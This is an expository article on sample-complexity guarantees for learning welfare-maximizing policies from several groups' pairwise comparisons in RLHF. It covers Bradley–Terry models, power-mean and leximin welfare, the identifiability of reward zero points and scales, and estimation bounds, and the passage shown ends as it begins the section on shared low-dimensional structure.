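# Statistical guarantees for learning welfare-maximizing policies from the comparisons of several groups

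## The learning problem: groups, comparisons and welfare

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments. People compare pairs of responses and pick the one they prefer. An algorithm uses their choices to fit a reward function, which gives every response a number. Developers then adjust the model so that its responses score higher. The standard version of RLHF fits a single reward function to everybody's choices.

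A single reward function is a poor summary when groups of people want different things. The multi-group version of the problem therefore uses a separate reward function for each group and combines them only when the learner chooses one policy, or way of responding, for everyone. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, offers several standards for that choice, such as the average benefit across groups or the benefit to the group that does worst. The statistical question is how many comparisons the learner needs to find a policy close to the best one by the chosen standard.

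### What one comparison records

Each comparison starts with a prompt $s$ drawn from a fixed distribution $\rho$, such as the questions that users typically send. Existing models usually generate the two responses, $a_1$ and $a_0$. A member of group $m$ reads both and picks one. The record contains the prompt, the two responses, the pick and the group's label. The mathematics is the same whether a group is a country, a profession or a single person.

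People are not perfectly consistent, and members of one group do not always agree, so the theory treats the pick as a random event. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $R_m(s,a)$ is the reward that group $m$ attaches to response $a$, then

$$P_m(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_0 \mid s) = \sigma\big(R_m(s,a_1) - R_m(s,a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

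Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response wins 73% of comparisons, and with a gap of 2 it wins 88%. These percentages can also describe a split within the group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines a group's preference as the share of its members who prefer one response to the other. Under that definition, a reward gap of 1 means that about a quarter of the group prefers the lower-reward response, but the group's reward function doesn't show these members' preferences separately.

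The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to all of a group's rewards would not change any of its choices, so the comparisons do not determine the zero point of each group's scale. This becomes a problem when welfare depends on reward levels.

With thousands of prompts and no two responses alike, the learner cannot estimate a separate reward for each response. It needs some assumption that carries information from one response to another. Most of the theory assumes a linear reward,

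$$R_m(s,a) = \theta_m^\top \phi(s,a),$$

where the feature map $\phi$ turns a prompt and a response into a list of $d$ numbers and $\theta_m$ holds the weights that group $m$ puts on them. The learner knows $\phi$ and has to estimate $\theta_m$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that in a language model such features usually come from removing the last layer of the pre-trained network. They also admit the simplification: in InstructGPT, the OpenAI model they take as their example, reward training can change the features too, whereas their theorems hold them fixed. The linear assumption also requires the features to capture everything that any group cares about. If one group minds sarcasm and no combination of features registers it, more comparisons will not help.

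Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, consider $M$ groups with $n$ comparisons each, for a total of $N = Mn$. Their setting is offline, meaning that the dataset is complete before learning begins. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defend this setting on the grounds that human feedback is slow and expensive to collect. However, the learner cannot request comparisons of response pairs missing from the dataset.

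### From rewards to welfare

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a response to each prompt. A deterministic policy always gives the same response to the same prompt; a randomized one draws from a distribution over responses. The group value of a policy is the reward that group $m$ can expect from it, averaged over prompts and over any randomness in the policy:

$$V_m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho,\; a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[R_m(s,a)\big].$$

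Each policy thus comes with a list of $M$ numbers, and a welfare function turns the list into one. The power means form the standard family. For positive group values and an exponent $p \le 1$ other than zero,

$$W_p(V_1,\dots,V_M) = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} V_m^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the plain average, or utilitarian welfare.

The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, but $W_p$ has a limit as $p \to 0$. For small $p$, $V_m^p = e^{p\log V_m}$ is close to $1 + p\log V_m$, so $\log W_p$ is close to $\frac{1}{p}\log\big(1 + p\cdot\text{average of }\log V_m\big)$. This tends to the average of the $\log V_m$, so $W_p$ tends to the geometric mean $(V_1 V_2\cdots V_M)^{1/M}$, which is Nash welfare.

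As $p$ falls toward $-\infty$, $W_p$ approaches the smallest group value, $v$. For negative $p$, the average of the $V_m^p$ lies between $v^p/M$ and $v^p$, so $W_p$ lies between $v$ and $v\cdot M^{1/|p|}$, and $M^{1/|p|}$ tends to 1 as $p$ falls. The limit is called max-min welfare because the learner maximizes a minimum. For two groups with values 0.9 and 0.4, welfare is 0.65 at $p=1$, 0.60 at $p=0$, 0.55 at $p=-1$ and 0.43 at $p=-10$, and it approaches 0.40 as $p$ falls further. The exponent sets how much a gain to the better-off group can make up for a loss to the worse-off one.

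The choice of this family is not arbitrary. Zhong and colleagues take it from a theorem of social choice theory that derives it from six axioms. Welfare should rise when a group's value rises, should not depend on the groups' names, and should vary continuously. A group that fares equally under two policies should have no influence on which of them ranks higher. Multiplying all values by the same positive number should leave the ranking alone. The last axiom, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that moving value from a better-off group to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, never lowers welfare; it is the reason for stopping at $p = 1$. (Zhong and colleagues write the family with sums and a plain product in place of means. The ranking of policies is the same.)

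Max-min welfare, the limiting case, depends only on the worst-off group. Leximin uses the other groups to break ties. To compare two policies, sort each list of group values from lowest to highest and compare the lowest entries; if they are equal, compare the second lowest, and continue until a difference appears. For example, $(0.3, 0.5, 0.6)$ and $(0.3, 0.4, 0.9)$ have the same max-min welfare, 0.3. Leximin ranks the first list higher because 0.5 exceeds 0.4, even though the second list has the higher average. For any two given lists, the power mean with a sufficiently negative exponent ranks them as leximin does, which is why several papers call the limit $p\to-\infty$ leximin and others call it max-min. Leximin and max-min can rank policies differently when the lowest values are tied, or so close that the learner cannot tell which is lower. Leximin also orders policies without assigning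 them a number, and the ordering is not continuous, because an arbitrarily small change in the lowest value can override a large change in the next.

### Two groups and three responses

Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Group 1 assigns them rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0. Group 2 assigns them 0, 1/2 and 1, so B is the compromise.

The first learner ignores the group labels and pools the comparisons, with equal numbers from each group on each pair. Group 1 picks A over C 73% of the time and group 2 does so 27% of the time, so the pooled rate is 50%. The pooled rate is also 50% for A against B, where the groups' rates are 62% and 38%, and for B against C. A single reward function fitted to these data therefore gives all three responses the same reward, however many comparisons there are.

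The second learner keeps the labels. Group 1's picks show rates of 62% and 73%, and inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives reward gaps of 1/2 and 1. With about 70 comparisons of A and B from each group, the standard error of the observed share is about 6 percentage points, half the distance between 62% and 50%, so even a small dataset begins to show that the groups disagree. If the learner sets the reward of each group's least-liked response to zero, it recovers the rewards above and can compute each policy's welfare.

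| Policy | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Utilitarian | Nash | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always C | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A or C by coin flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Among the three single responses, Nash welfare, max-min welfare, leximin and every power mean with $p$ below 1 select B. Utilitarian welfare gives all three the same score, so pooling does not reduce utilitarian welfare here.

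Zhong and colleagues open their paper with a more general version, in which the compromise is worth $1-\epsilon$ to both groups for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, and they state that pooled comparisons cannot separate the three responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is true only at $\epsilon = 1/2$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the compromise wins about 59% of pooled comparisons against either extreme, so a single reward function would correctly rank it first. Their statement holds for every $\epsilon$ if people always pick the response they like better, but then the picks carry no information about the size of a reward gap. When the compromise is worth less than 1/2, the pooled reward ranks it last. For example, if the compromise, B, is worth 0.4, A beats it in 52% of pooled comparisons, even though B still has higher Nash and max-min welfare than A or C alone.

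A second complication is that the coin flip in the last row of the table gives each group 1/2. Welfare depends only on the group values, so the coin flip ties with B under every welfare function. A pooled learner that broke its three-way tie at random would reach the same group values by luck.

The lucky result with equal groups disappears when group 1 supplies 70% of the comparisons. A then beats B in 55% of pooled comparisons and C in 59%, and the fitted reward ranks A first. The learner always answers A, and group 2 gets nothing, although a policy worth 1/2 to both groups was available. Chakraborty and colleagues prove more generally that a single reward trained on pooled data is fitted to the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. They also show this in an experiment with movie reviews, where a majority of the simulated raters cared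 about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity.

Group values average over prompts and responses first, and the welfare function then combines the groups. In the March 2024 version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues reverse this order for Nash welfare, multiplying the groups' rewards at each prompt and then averaging the products over prompts. Suppose a policy answers A to half of all prompts and C to the rest, with the rewards as above. Each group's value is 1/2, and so is the Nash welfare of the group values, but the product is zero at every prompt. Averaging first makes sense if the same people ask many questions and a good answer tomorrow can make up for a poor one today. The case for the per-prompt version is stronger when people ask a question only once, such as one about a diagnosis.

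### How to read a guarantee

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the learner returns and $\pi^\star$ the best policy in the class under consideration. The suboptimality of $\hat\pi$ is the welfare it gives up,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) = W\big(V(\pi^\star)\big) - W\big(V(\hat\pi)\big).$$

In the example, always answering A has suboptimality 1/2 for max-min welfare and 0 for utilitarian welfare. Suboptimality also depends on the scale of $W$. If ten groups each receive 1/2, Nash welfare is 0.5 when defined as the geometric mean and about 0.001 when defined as the product. A suboptimality of 0.001 is negligible for the geometric mean but about as large as the entire welfare for the product, so bounds for the two versions cannot be compared directly.

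Because the data are random, no theorem can promise low suboptimality every time. A typical guarantee reads: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of this form for a single reward function, covering the error in the estimated weights and, under conditions on the data, the suboptimality of the resulting policy. The probability refers to the draw of the dataset, not to the share of prompts or people for whom the policy works. If we could collect new comparisons many times, the bound would fail for at most a fraction $\delta$ of the datasets.

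Sample complexity is the same statement solved for $n$. To bring the error below a target $\varepsilon$, it is enough to have

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{C^2\,\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $C = 1$, $d = 100$ features and $\delta = 0.05$, an error of 0.1 requires about 10,300 comparisons. Halving the error to 0.05 quadruples this to about 41,200. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the requirement. Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.05% raises 10,300 only to about 10,800, because $\delta$ enters through a logarithm. For the same reason, requiring the bound to hold for all $M$ groups at once, which replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ by $\log(M/\delta)$, adds few comparisons per group. But $n$ counts the comparisons of one group, so twenty groups, each estimated on its own, need more than 200,000 in total.

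The value $C = 1$ was for illustration, and real constants can be very large. In the bound of Zhu and colleagues, the required $n$ carries a factor $(2 + e^{b} + e^{-b})^2$, where $b$ is the largest reward that the assumptions allow. This factor is about 26 for $b = 1$ and about 22,600 for $b = 5$. It grows so quickly because the logistic curve flattens at large reward gaps. A gap of 5 yields 99.3% agreement and a gap of 6 yields 99.8%, and telling those apart takes a great many comparisons. The suboptimality bound has a further factor, the coverage coefficient $C^\star$, which is large when the dataset holds little information about the responses that the best policy would give. Such theorems are much more reliable for showing how the requirement grows with $d$, $n$, $M$ and $\varepsilon$ than for estimating how many people to hire.

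### Where the question came from

The theory for a single reward came first. In January 2023, Zhu and colleagues showed that a good estimate of the reward does not by itself give a good policy. They constructed a problem with four responses in which the policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1, while the suboptimality of a pessimistic policy, chosen after lowering the estimated rewards of poorly covered responses, shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Later that year, Zhan and colleagues, who knew of no earlier guarantee for the offline setting besides Zhu's, extended the analysis from linear rewards to general classes of reward functions, including neural networks. In their bound, a measure of the richness of the class replaces $d$, and the sample complexity again grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

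Both papers assume one reward function for everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues criticized this assumption in February 2024 and proposed maximizing the reward of the worst-off group instead. Their impossibility theorem concerns the gap that a single reward leaves even with unlimited data. It does not cover how many comparisons are enough when each group has its own reward. Zhong and colleagues addressed that question in March 2024, with bounds for Nash, utilitarian and leximin welfare that assume the groups' rewards share a few underlying directions.

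At the end of April came Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, who describe the work of Zhong and colleagues as concurrent with their own. They allow more general feature maps, and they also study separate policies for separate people and labelers who misreport their preferences to sway the result. Their welfare family is different too. In place of the axiom about multiplying all values by a common number they require that adding a common number to all rewards leave the ranking unchanged, which leads to

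$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\alpha R_m}\Big).$$

This formula gives the average in the limit $\alpha \to 0$ and the minimum as $\alpha \to -\infty$, but no value of $\alpha$ gives Nash welfare. Park and colleagues apply it to the rewards of each response before averaging over responses, so in the example above, the coin flip between A and C scores 0 in the max-min limit and B scores 1/2.

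## What comparisons reveal about welfare, and what they leave open

The choice between the welfare families of Zhong and colleagues and of Park and colleagues matters in practice because comparisons do not fully determine the rewards. Two sets of rewards can predict exactly the same answers but favor different policies, in which case the learner cannot tell which policy is better, however much data it has.

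### Reward differences in units of noise

Because the answers depend only on reward differences, a learner could even shift a group's rewards by a different amount for each prompt without changing any predicted probability. Averaged over prompts, these shifts add the same unknown constant to the group's value for every policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives the usual advice to impose a normalization or use the learned reward only for comparisons and rankings. With one group, either approach is harmless because adding the same constant to every policy's value does not change which policy is best. With several groups, the best policy under some welfare functions depends on the constants.

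In the linear model, the level of each group's reward depends on the origin of the feature map. The reward $\theta_m^\top\phi(s,a)$ has no constant term, so for a given feature map, data that determine $\theta_m$ also determine the reward's level. If we add a fixed vector $v$ to every feature vector, all feature differences stay the same and so does the estimate of $\theta_m$, but group $m$'s rewards all shift by $\theta_m^\top v$, an amount that differs between groups. When the features come from a language model's last layer, their origin was not chosen with welfare in mind.

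The unit of reward is also a matter of convention. If we multiply a reward gap of 1 by 10, the predicted agreement rises from 73% to 99.995%, although the order of the responses is the same, a sensitivity to scale that *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) calls a fundamental limitation of the model. The learner thus infers the size of a gap from how consistently people answer. A factor $\beta_m > 0$ for each group's consistency makes this explicit:

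$$P_m(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_0 \mid s) = \sigma\big(\beta_m\,[R_m(s,a_1) - R_m(s,a_0)]\big).$$

Only the product of $\beta_m$ and the reward gap affects the answers. The multi-group theorems set $\beta_m = 1$ for every group, which makes the unit of reward the gap at which 73% of answers favor the better response. Without that assumption, even unlimited data give the learner only a value $\hat V_m$ that is related to the true one by

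$$V_m(\pi) = \frac{\hat V_m(\pi)}{\beta_m} + b_m,$$

with $\beta_m$ and $b_m$ both unknown.

### What each welfare function needs

Two axioms describe when a welfare function can identify the best policy despite this uncertainty. *Independence of individual zeros* requires that the best policy stay the same when we add a separate constant $c_m$ to each group's values. *Independence of individual scales* requires the same when we multiply each group's values by a separate positive constant. Zhong and colleagues note that within the power-mean family, only utilitarian welfare satisfies the first axiom and only Nash welfare satisfies the second. Utilitarian welfare satisfies the first because the added constants change the average of the groups' values by the same amount for every policy, and Nash welfare satisfies the second because the multipliers change the product of those values by the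 same factor for every policy.

Max-min welfare satisfies neither, because identifying the worst-off group requires comparing the levels of different groups' values.

| Welfare function | Same constant added to all groups | Separate constant for each group | Separate scale for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Same ranking | Same ranking | Can change |
| Nash | Can change | Can change | Same ranking |
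| Max-min, leximin | Same ranking | Can change | Can change |
| Log-sum-exp family of Park and colleagues | Same ranking | Can change | Can change |

Adding a common constant to every reward does not change the ranking under the log-sum-exp family, but changing the unit of reward can, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the ranking as doubling $\alpha$.

Social choice theorists have worked out which rules are possible under each kind of comparability. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) tabulates the results for rules that satisfy a standard set of axioms, including that the ranking of two options may depend only on how people value those two. If neither units nor levels are comparable across people, no rule satisfies the axioms, which is Arrow's impossibility theorem. Comparable units allow the sum, and comparable levels allow the minimum or the maximum. Nash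 welfare and the intermediate power means require everyone's scale to have a meaningful zero. Roberts (2006) stresses that even when both differences and levels are comparable, the feasible rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

If all groups' comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model with equal noise, they determine utility differences in comparable units but not utility levels. This is enough for utilitarian welfare, but every guarantee for Nash or max-min welfare relies on a further assumption about levels. If the noise may differ between groups, the comparisons alone are not enough for any of the three rules.

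### The zero point

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) uses an example in which one option gives two people (3, 0) and another gives them (1, 1). If we treat these as the rewards of responses A and B for groups 1 and 2, and add a constant $c$ to all four, the Nash welfare (the product of the two groups' rewards) is $(3+c)c$ for A and $(1+c)^2$ for B. A's Nash welfare minus B's is $c - 1$, so B's is higher when $c$ is below 1 and A's is higher when $c$ is above 1.

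| $c$ | Values under A | Values under B | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | (13, 10) | (11, 11) | 130 | 121 |

In every row, group 1 picks A in 88% of comparisons and group 2 picks it in 27%. More comparisons would make the estimates of these percentages more precise but would provide no information about $c$.

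The best policy still depends on the constant $c$ when policies can be randomized. If the policy answers A with probability $q$, the product is largest at $q = (1+c)/4$ for $c$ up to 3, so the best probability rises gradually from one quarter at $c = 0$ to 1 at $c = 3$.

B is better under max-min welfare in every row, but adding a different constant to each group's rewards can reverse this ranking. If we add 4 to group 2's rewards alone, A gives (3, 4) and B gives (1, 5), so A has the higher minimum. The comparisons are again unchanged.

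### Two ways to set the zero

In the first version of their paper, from March 2024, Zhong and colleagues borrow a solution from bargaining theory. At each prompt, they subtract the reward of a group's least-liked response from that group's rewards, so Nash welfare multiplies the groups' gains over their worst outcomes. Any constant added to a group's rewards cancels, and rescaling a group's rewards only multiplies the whole product by a constant. This version of Nash welfare therefore doesn't require a known zero for each group's rewards or equal noise across groups.

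With only A and B available, the gains are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so both products are zero. A policy that chooses A with probability $q$ has product $2q(1-q)$, which is largest for a coin flip. Each group then gets half of its largest possible gain. This is consistent with a known guarantee that Nash bargaining, under a convexity condition, gives each of $M$ parties at least $1/M$ of its largest possible gain. The coin flip would still maximize the product if group 1 stood to gain 200 instead of 2. That is an advantage if the size of the estimated gap is mostly noise, but a serious drawback if group 1 really does have so much more at stake.

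The solution also makes the choice between A and B depend on responses that nobody wants. Suppose a third response, D, gives (0, −1). The gains are now (3, 1) for A and (1, 2) for B, and A wins because the product of its gains is 3 and B's is 2. If D gives (−2, −1) instead, the gains are (5, 1) and (3, 2), and B wins by 6 to 5. Group 1 loses the response it prefers because it dislikes D more than before. The method avoids the impossibility theorem by dropping the axiom that the choice between A and B may depend only on the values of those two responses.

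The suboptimality bound for this version of Nash welfare requires data that cover the least-liked responses as well as the best ones. For a language model, the least-liked response is probably abuse or gibberish, and developers rarely collect comparisons of such text. Zhong and colleagues mention the reward of a reference policy as an alternative zero point. The current model would be a natural reference, but a new policy can leave a group worse off than the current model does. Two negative gains have a positive product, so the learner must also consider only policies under which every group gains.

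In the current version of the paper, Zhong and colleagues instead add a fixed constant $C_0$ to every reward. They require $C_0 > BL$, where $B$ bounds the length of $\theta_m$ and $L$ bounds the length of the feature vectors, so no reward can be negative. This constant plays the role of $c$ in the example and likewise cancels from every comparison.

A large $C_0$ makes Nash welfare nearly utilitarian. Let $\bar V$ be the average of the group values before the shift and $D_V$ their average squared distance from $\bar V$. For values much smaller than $C_0$,

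$$\log(C_0 + V_m) \approx \log C_0 + \frac{V_m}{C_0} - \frac{V_m^2}{2C_0^2}.$$

Averaging over groups and taking the exponential gives

$$\Big(\prod_{m=1}^M (C_0 + V_m)\Big)^{1/M} \approx C_0 + \bar V - \frac{D_V}{2C_0}.$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is utilitarian welfare. Only the third depends on inequality, and it shrinks as $C_0$ grows. In the example, A's average is 0.5 higher than B's, and at $C_0 = 10$ the inequality penalty on A is only 0.11. For a general exponent $p$, the penalty is $(1-p)D_V/(2C_0)$, so $p = 0$ with $C_0 = 10$ penalizes inequality about as much as $p = -9$ with $C_0 = 100$. If $p$ decreases in proportion to $C_0$ as $C_0$ grows, the power mean minus $C_0$ tends to the log-sum-exp formula of Park and colleagues.

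An analyst who sets a large bound $B$ just to be safe in the proof therefore also weakens the protection of worse-off groups. In the example, a reward of 3 already requires $C_0 > 3$, and A wins. Adding $C_0$ also makes Nash welfare sensitive to unequal noise, because the unknown factor $\beta_m$ multiplies the reward before $C_0$ is added.

Zhong and colleagues criticize an experiment by Bakker and colleagues (2022) for neglecting the zero point. In that experiment, utilitarian, Nash and leximin welfare led to similar average ratings and similar outcomes for the most dissenting participants. If the values were far above zero relative to their spread, Nash welfare would rank options much as utilitarian welfare does, which would explain why those two agreed. It would not explain why leximin gave similar results, because adding the same constant to all values doesn't change the leximin ranking.

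### Groups that answer more consistently

The equal-noise assumption can also reverse a utilitarian choice. Suppose group 1 prefers A to B by 1 and group 2 prefers B to A by 1.2, so B has the higher average by 0.1. Group 1's answers are less noisy, with $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, so group 1 picks A in 88% of comparisons and group 2 picks B in 77%. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ for both groups infers gaps of 2 for group 1 and 1.2 for group 2, and therefore chooses A. The suboptimality stays at 0.1 however large the dataset is.

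Members of a group may answer consistently because they care a great deal, or because they know the subject, took their time or happen to agree with one another. When people answer only once or twice, the learner can hardly tell agreement between members from consistency within each member. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes such a dataset, with fewer than three votes per user on average. If a group always gives the same answer, no finite reward gap fits its answers best, and the bound on $\theta_m$ determines how much weight the group gets.

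The consistency factors can be estimated when all annotators share the same underlying scores. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares ranking methods that include versions of the Bradley–Terry model with a separate noise level for each annotator, and these versions assume shared scores. Under that assumption, if one annotator picks the higher-scoring option in a pair 88% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time, the first must be twice as consistent. If each group has its own reward function, the gap could equally well arise because the first annotator cares twice as much about the difference between the options.

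Money could provide an external unit. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), participants compare options with known payments, and the formula for their choices multiplies both the payment difference and the unknown preferences by the same $\beta$. We can therefore estimate $\beta$ from how the payments affect choices, and dividing by it expresses the preferences in money. But measuring welfare in money treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, which is hard to defend when some groups are much poorer than others.

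Ratings are also hard to compare across people. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that on a scale from 0 to 100, one person may give scores between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. Rating everything against a single reference response only partly solves this. Two references, such as a correct and an incorrect translation, could arguably fix both ends of everyone's scale. But groups with opposed interests may have no such pair, because the best response for one group can be the worst for another.

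### Learning the exponent from past judgments

Group comparisons do not determine the exponent $p$ either, since it describes how a decision-maker weighs one group against another. Pardeshi and colleagues ask whether a learner can infer $p$ from the decision-maker's past judgments. They assume each option's value to each group is known and positive. The learner sees either a welfare score for each option or only which of two options the decision-maker preferred. Groups may have different weights, which the learner may or may not know.

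With equal weights, (4, 1) and (2, 2) have the same welfare at $p = 0$, and a single judgment that (2, 2) is better shows that the decision-maker's exponent is negative. In general, the preferred option in a pair can switch at fewer than $2M$ values of $p$, so $n$ pairs divide the exponents into at most about $2Mn$ intervals. All exponents within an interval imply the same $n$ answers. The number of intervals is far smaller than the $2^n$ conceivable patterns of answers, which is why the number of judgments needs to grow only with $\log M$ when the weights are known.

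| What the decision-maker provides | Judgments needed, weights known | Judgments needed, weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare scores | $\xi^2$ | $\xi^2 M\log M$ |
| Preferences without errors | $\log M$ | $M\log M$ |
| Preferences, each reversed with probability $\rho$ | $\log M/(1-2\rho)^2$ | $M\log M/(1-2\rho)^2$ |
| Preferences with logistic noise | $\tau^2\kappa^2$ | $\tau^2\kappa^2 M\log M$ |

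The entries are growth rates for a fixed target error and omit constants. If group values lie between $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$, then $\xi = u_{\max}(u_{\max}-u_{\min})$ and $\kappa = \log(u_{\max}/u_{\min})$; $\tau$ is the largest consistency factor that the model allows the decision-maker. For preferences without errors and known weights, the full bound states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned rule's share of misordered pairs exceeds that of the best rule in the family by at most

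$$16\sqrt{\frac{2(\log_2 M + 1)\log(n+1) + \log(8/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For 20 groups, an excess of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, this requires about 4.3 million judgments.

In simulations, far smaller samples were useful. Pardeshi and colleagues took the preferences of 18 stakeholders in a food-donation service, chose an exponent and weights, and tried to recover them. With 50 to 800 noisy welfare scores, the learned exponent moved toward the true value of 2.72, which favors inequality because it is above 1. With 500 to 8,000 noisy preferences and a true exponent of −1.62, predictions improved with more data, but the learned exponent varied more. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing a negative exponent has little effect on the fit. A learner can therefore predict a decision-maker's choices well and still be unsure of the exponent $p$.

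The zero point also affects what a comparison implies about the exponent. If the decision-maker prefers B to A in the earlier example, the exponent must be below 0 when $c = 1$, below about −0.5 when $c = 2$, and below about −4.4 when $c = 10$. The simulations took their group values from models that other researchers had fitted to pairwise comparisons, and Pardeshi and colleagues leave errors in such estimates to future work. Subtracting each group's minimum does not make the values suitable for their theorems, because it produces zeros, for which $\kappa$ is infinite.

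A decision-maker's judgments could still help determine the constant. If someone known to maximize Nash welfare picks B, then $c$ must be below 1, and with enough varied judgments a learner might estimate $c$ and $p$ together. The bounds above do not cover the case where $c$ is also unknown. When the constant is large, the learner would mainly learn the ratio $(1-p)/C_0$ from the judgments, which is nearly all it needs to choose a policy.

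## Estimating group rewards, separately and through a shared structure

The guarantees in the rest of the theory assume that each group's zero point and noise level are known. The learner still has to estimate the weights $\theta_m$, most simply by fitting each group's comparisons separately.

### One group at a time

For a single group, let $x_i$ be the feature vector of the first response in comparison $i$ minus that of the second. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the person picked the first response and −1 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the observed pick had probability $\sigma(y_i\,\theta^\top x_i)$. The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the weight vector that makes the observed picks most probable, which is also the one that minimizes

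$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\big(y_i\,\theta^\top x_i\big)$$

among vectors of length at most $B$. This function is convex, so standard software can find the minimum.

Zhu and colleagues measure the error of $\hat\theta$ with a norm that depends on the data. Let

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top, \qquad \|v\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}.$$

Since $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the average of $(v^\top x_i)^2$, $\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_\Sigma$ is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps over the pairs the group compared. Errors that leave those gaps unchanged don't increase the norm. In one of their examples, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so comparisons give information only about the second weight, and the estimate of the first could be off by any amount without affecting the norm.

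The same problem arises on a larger scale if people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes. When every response has its own feature, the data can determine the reward gap between a poem and a recipe only if some chain of comparisons connects them.

When the data do cover every direction, the bound states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_\Sigma \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

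The $d/n$ comes from noise in the slope of $\ell$. At the true weights the slope would be zero with unlimited data. With $n$ comparisons it is random, and each of the $d$ directions adds about $1/n$ to its squared size. This noise pushes the minimum of $\ell$ away from the true weights, and the curvature of $\ell$ limits how far. A comparison with reward gap $z$ contributes curvature in proportion to

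$$\sigma'(z) = \frac{1}{2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}},$$

which is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest value that $\sigma'(z)$ can take, and $1/\gamma^2$ is the factor from the first section that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

Large gaps are harder to estimate, but the difficulty grows more slowly than the bound implies. To estimate the gap between two responses with a standard error of 0.5, a learner needs about 20 comparisons if the true gap is 1 and about 600 if it is 5. This number grows as $1/\sigma'(z)$, whereas the theorem's requirement grows as $1/\gamma^2$. The proof combines the largest possible noise with the smallest possible curvature, but a comparison with a nearly certain outcome has little noise as well as little curvature.

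Zhu and colleagues state this bound with $\gamma = 1/(2 + e^{LB} + e^{-LB})$, where $LB$ is the largest possible reward. But two rewards between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by $2LB$. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the current version of the multi-group paper discussed above, uses $2LB$ instead, as do Zhu and colleagues in a later theorem. For a largest reward of 5, the change raises $1/\gamma^2$ from the earlier figure of 22,600 to about 485 million. If most reward gaps in a dataset are below 2, neither number is a useful guide to the actual error.

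Annotators often rank several responses at once, and a ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. OpenAI fitted InstructGPT's reward model to such pairs as if they were separate comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues prove that this also gives an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of rankings. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs but counts as one observation, because all six outcomes come from a single judgment.

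To cover $M$ groups at once, we can let each group's bound fail with probability at most $\delta/M$, so the chance that any of them fails is at most $\delta$. This stricter requirement adds only a logarithmic term because the probability of a large error falls exponentially with the square of the error. With $d = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, going from one group to 24 raises the numerator of the bound from 103 to 106, so each group needs about 3% more comparisons. The argument works even if the groups' data are dependent, for example because the same person belongs to two groups. The main drawback of separate estimation is that no group's estimate benefits from the other groups' data.

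### Directions that groups share

Zhong and colleagues reduce this cost by assuming that all groups' weights lie in one low-dimensional space:

$$\theta_m = U w_m.$$

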